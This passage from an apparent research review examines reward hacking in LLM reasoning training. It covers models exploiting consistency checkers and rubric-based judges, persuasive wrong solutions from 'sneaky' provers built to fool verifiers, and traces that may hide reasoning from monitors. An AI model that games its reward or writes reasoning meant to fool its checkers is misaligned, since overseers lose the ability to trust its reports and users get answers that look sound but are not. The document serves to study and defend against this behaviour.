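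Models can also exploit a consistency reward. CLARITY begins with a short stage that rewards the model for discussing each option in turn. Without this stage, the reasoning became much shorter and more superficial, which made it easy for the consistency checker to approve. The reasoning also got worse with a smaller checker that caught 40% of inconsistencies, compared with 94% for the original.

### When the answer key is scarce or missing

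In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when researchers have few reliable answers to reward. They measured "faithfulness" by having an LLM judge whether the reasoning justifies the answer, which is closer to sufficiency than to faithfulness as defined in this report.

Trained on only eight mathematics problems, a Llama model came close to its maximum reward after 55 steps, when it had gained 10.8 points on a separate test. A mathematics-specialized Qwen model took 302 steps and gained 29.7 points. Llama's reasoning supported its correct answers much less often than Qwen's did, so Rahman and colleagues conclude that Llama was memorizing. Low sufficiency could therefore be a useful warning sign when a model's training reward rises quickly. But on science and graph problems, models that learned well and models that learned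 badly had similar rates of supported answers. The researchers could distinguish them only by also considering how varied the supported reasoning was.

They then trained two versions of a Llama base model on 43,500 mathematics prompts before reinforcement learning, one with full reasoning traces and the other with only final solutions. Full traces raised the rate of supported answers and improved learning from few examples, especially after extra pretraining on mathematical text. This fits the claim that well-supported reasoning helps a model learn, but the model also learned much else from the traces, including how to work through a problem at length.

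Rewards that used no answer key mostly failed. Agreement between several attempts is a reasonable sign of correctness in ordinary responses, and the R2PE benchmark used it as a baseline. But when Rahman and colleagues rewarded agreement, only the mathematics-specialized models improved. A general Qwen model got better at science at first but collapsed after about 500 steps, as its answers converged on whatever maximized agreement. Rewarding a model's confidence in its own output led to collapse in every setting tested.

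### Rubrics and LLM judges

For open-ended questions, developers often have an LLM judge check a response against a rubric, a list of criteria written for that question. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on medical and scientific questions this way. Three stronger models then graded the same responses. The exploitation rate is the share of newly credited criteria that all three rejected.

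With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake. They gave credit when a response met only part of a criterion, when they had to fill in claims it never made, or when it was only roughly on topic. A human rater who skims could easily make the same mistakes.

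A better judge didn't solve the whole problem. After medical training with the stronger judge, the three reference models preferred the trained model's response on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric. When they judged without it, they preferred the original model's response on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, their ratings without the rubric changed as follows:

| Quality | Change after training |
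|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things a response should contain, and only 9% to errors and other things to avoid, so adding material tended to raise the model's reward. In the terms of informal logic, something like sufficiency improved while acceptability and relevance got worse. The reference models may be biased against long responses, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the number of incorrect claims also rose.

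Researchers have since proposed several defences. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so the rubric varies from step to step. *RubricArmor* repairs rubrics before training starts. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) plants known biases in a judge to show exactly when a model begins to exploit one.

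In November 2026, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, went a step further and tried to predict exploitation before training. They studied 14 kinds of worthless answer that some judges accept as correct. Their prediction rests on exposure, the expected number of rewarded examples in each training step:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times P(\text{model writes it}) \times P(\text{judge accepts it}),$$

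where $N$ is the number of responses per step, 256 in their experiments. Suppose that one flaw appears in 4% of responses and the judge accepts it 30% of the time, while another appears in 0.5% and the judge accepts it 90% of the time. Their exposures are about 3.1 and 1.2. An audit of the judge alone would point to the flaw it accepts more often, but the model should exploit the more common one first.

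Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first flaw to take hold had the highest exposure in all 12 but the highest acceptance rate in only 6. A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did not predict whether it would be exploited. Of two closely related judges, the one with 97.9% accuracy was exploited in all three runs on hard questions, while the one with 93.3% accuracy was exploited in one.

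All the exploitation happened on hard questions. Few honest attempts succeed there, so an accepted fake stands out more from the rest of its group and has about 2.6 times the effect on training.

The experiments used one model with 1.5 billion parameters. It almost never produced the flaws by itself, so Lyu and colleagues had to plant them in its earlier training. By contrast, models write persuasive but wrong reasoning without prompting, and judges often accept it, so its exposure could be high from the start. Nobody has yet tested whether the formula works for this kind of reasoning.

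### Training for checkable solutions

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) included persuasive but incorrect solutions in the training. They trained small verifier models to predict whether a solution was correct. A "helpful" prover then learned to write correct solutions that the verifier accepted, while a "sneaky" prover learned to write incorrect ones that fooled it. The next verifier trained on solutions from both provers, so tricks that had fooled the previous verifier tended to fail.

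As training went on, people with limited time became better at checking the helpful prover's correct solutions but worse at checking the sneaky prover's wrong ones, which had become more convincing. Training relied on an answer key to distinguish right solutions from wrong ones, as the accuracy reward in *TRACE* does.

Training one model to be both correct and checkable can lower its accuracy, a loss researchers call the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) avoids it by leaving the solver unchanged and training a second model to translate its solutions into a form that is easier to check. The researchers judged that the translations became easier to follow, but left a proper test with people to future work. A faithful translation of the solver's text doesn't guarantee that the text reflects the computation behind the answer.

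### Whether to reward the trace

People who have to check an answer have good reason to want training to reward the reasoning. Training on answers alone produced legal reasoning that contradicted its own conclusion almost a third of the time, and nobody can check an answer against reasoning like that. Rewards for consistency, CIR and SR improved the text with little or no loss of accuracy. A high rating has become weaker evidence of a right answer, but that doesn't matter much to these readers if they go through the steps themselves.

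The case against rewarding argument quality is strongest for oversight, where someone reads the trace as evidence about the model. A trace is better evidence if nobody has trained the model to make it look good. When used alone, the structure reward in *TRACE* removed hedging, which may be the only visible sign that a model was unsure. In a 2025 paper on monitoring reasoning models, Baker and colleagues warned that such training risks promoting obfuscation. When Lin and colleagues left out the first stage of CLARITY, they suggested that the model may have hidden complex reasoning to avoid penalties. But shorter reasoning is also easier to produce, so their evidence doesn't settle whether the model was hiding anything.

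However, traces can be uninformative even when training doesn't reward them. After training that rewarded only answers, the trace had almost no bearing on the answer in 18 of the 40 puzzle tasks, so an overseer would have learned little from it.

Two of the methods above avoid some of this conflict. Training on a small set of expert traces before reinforcement learning improved both CIR and SR without continuing to reward the model for a judge's approval. The o3-mini traces were written as if for a student, though, so the model may also have learned to sound like a teacher. The other method, used by the translator, keeps an unrewarded trace for oversight and a separate, trained explanation for readers. Users would need to know that the explanation is an argument for the answer and not a record of how the model found it.

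None of these experiments planted hints to test whether rewarding argument quality changes what a model discloses, so for now the choice rests on indirect evidence. Researchers could train two copies of a model, one with such a reward and one without, and add hints that change their answers. If the rewarded copy mentioned the hints less often, the reward would have improved its arguments but made it disclose less.
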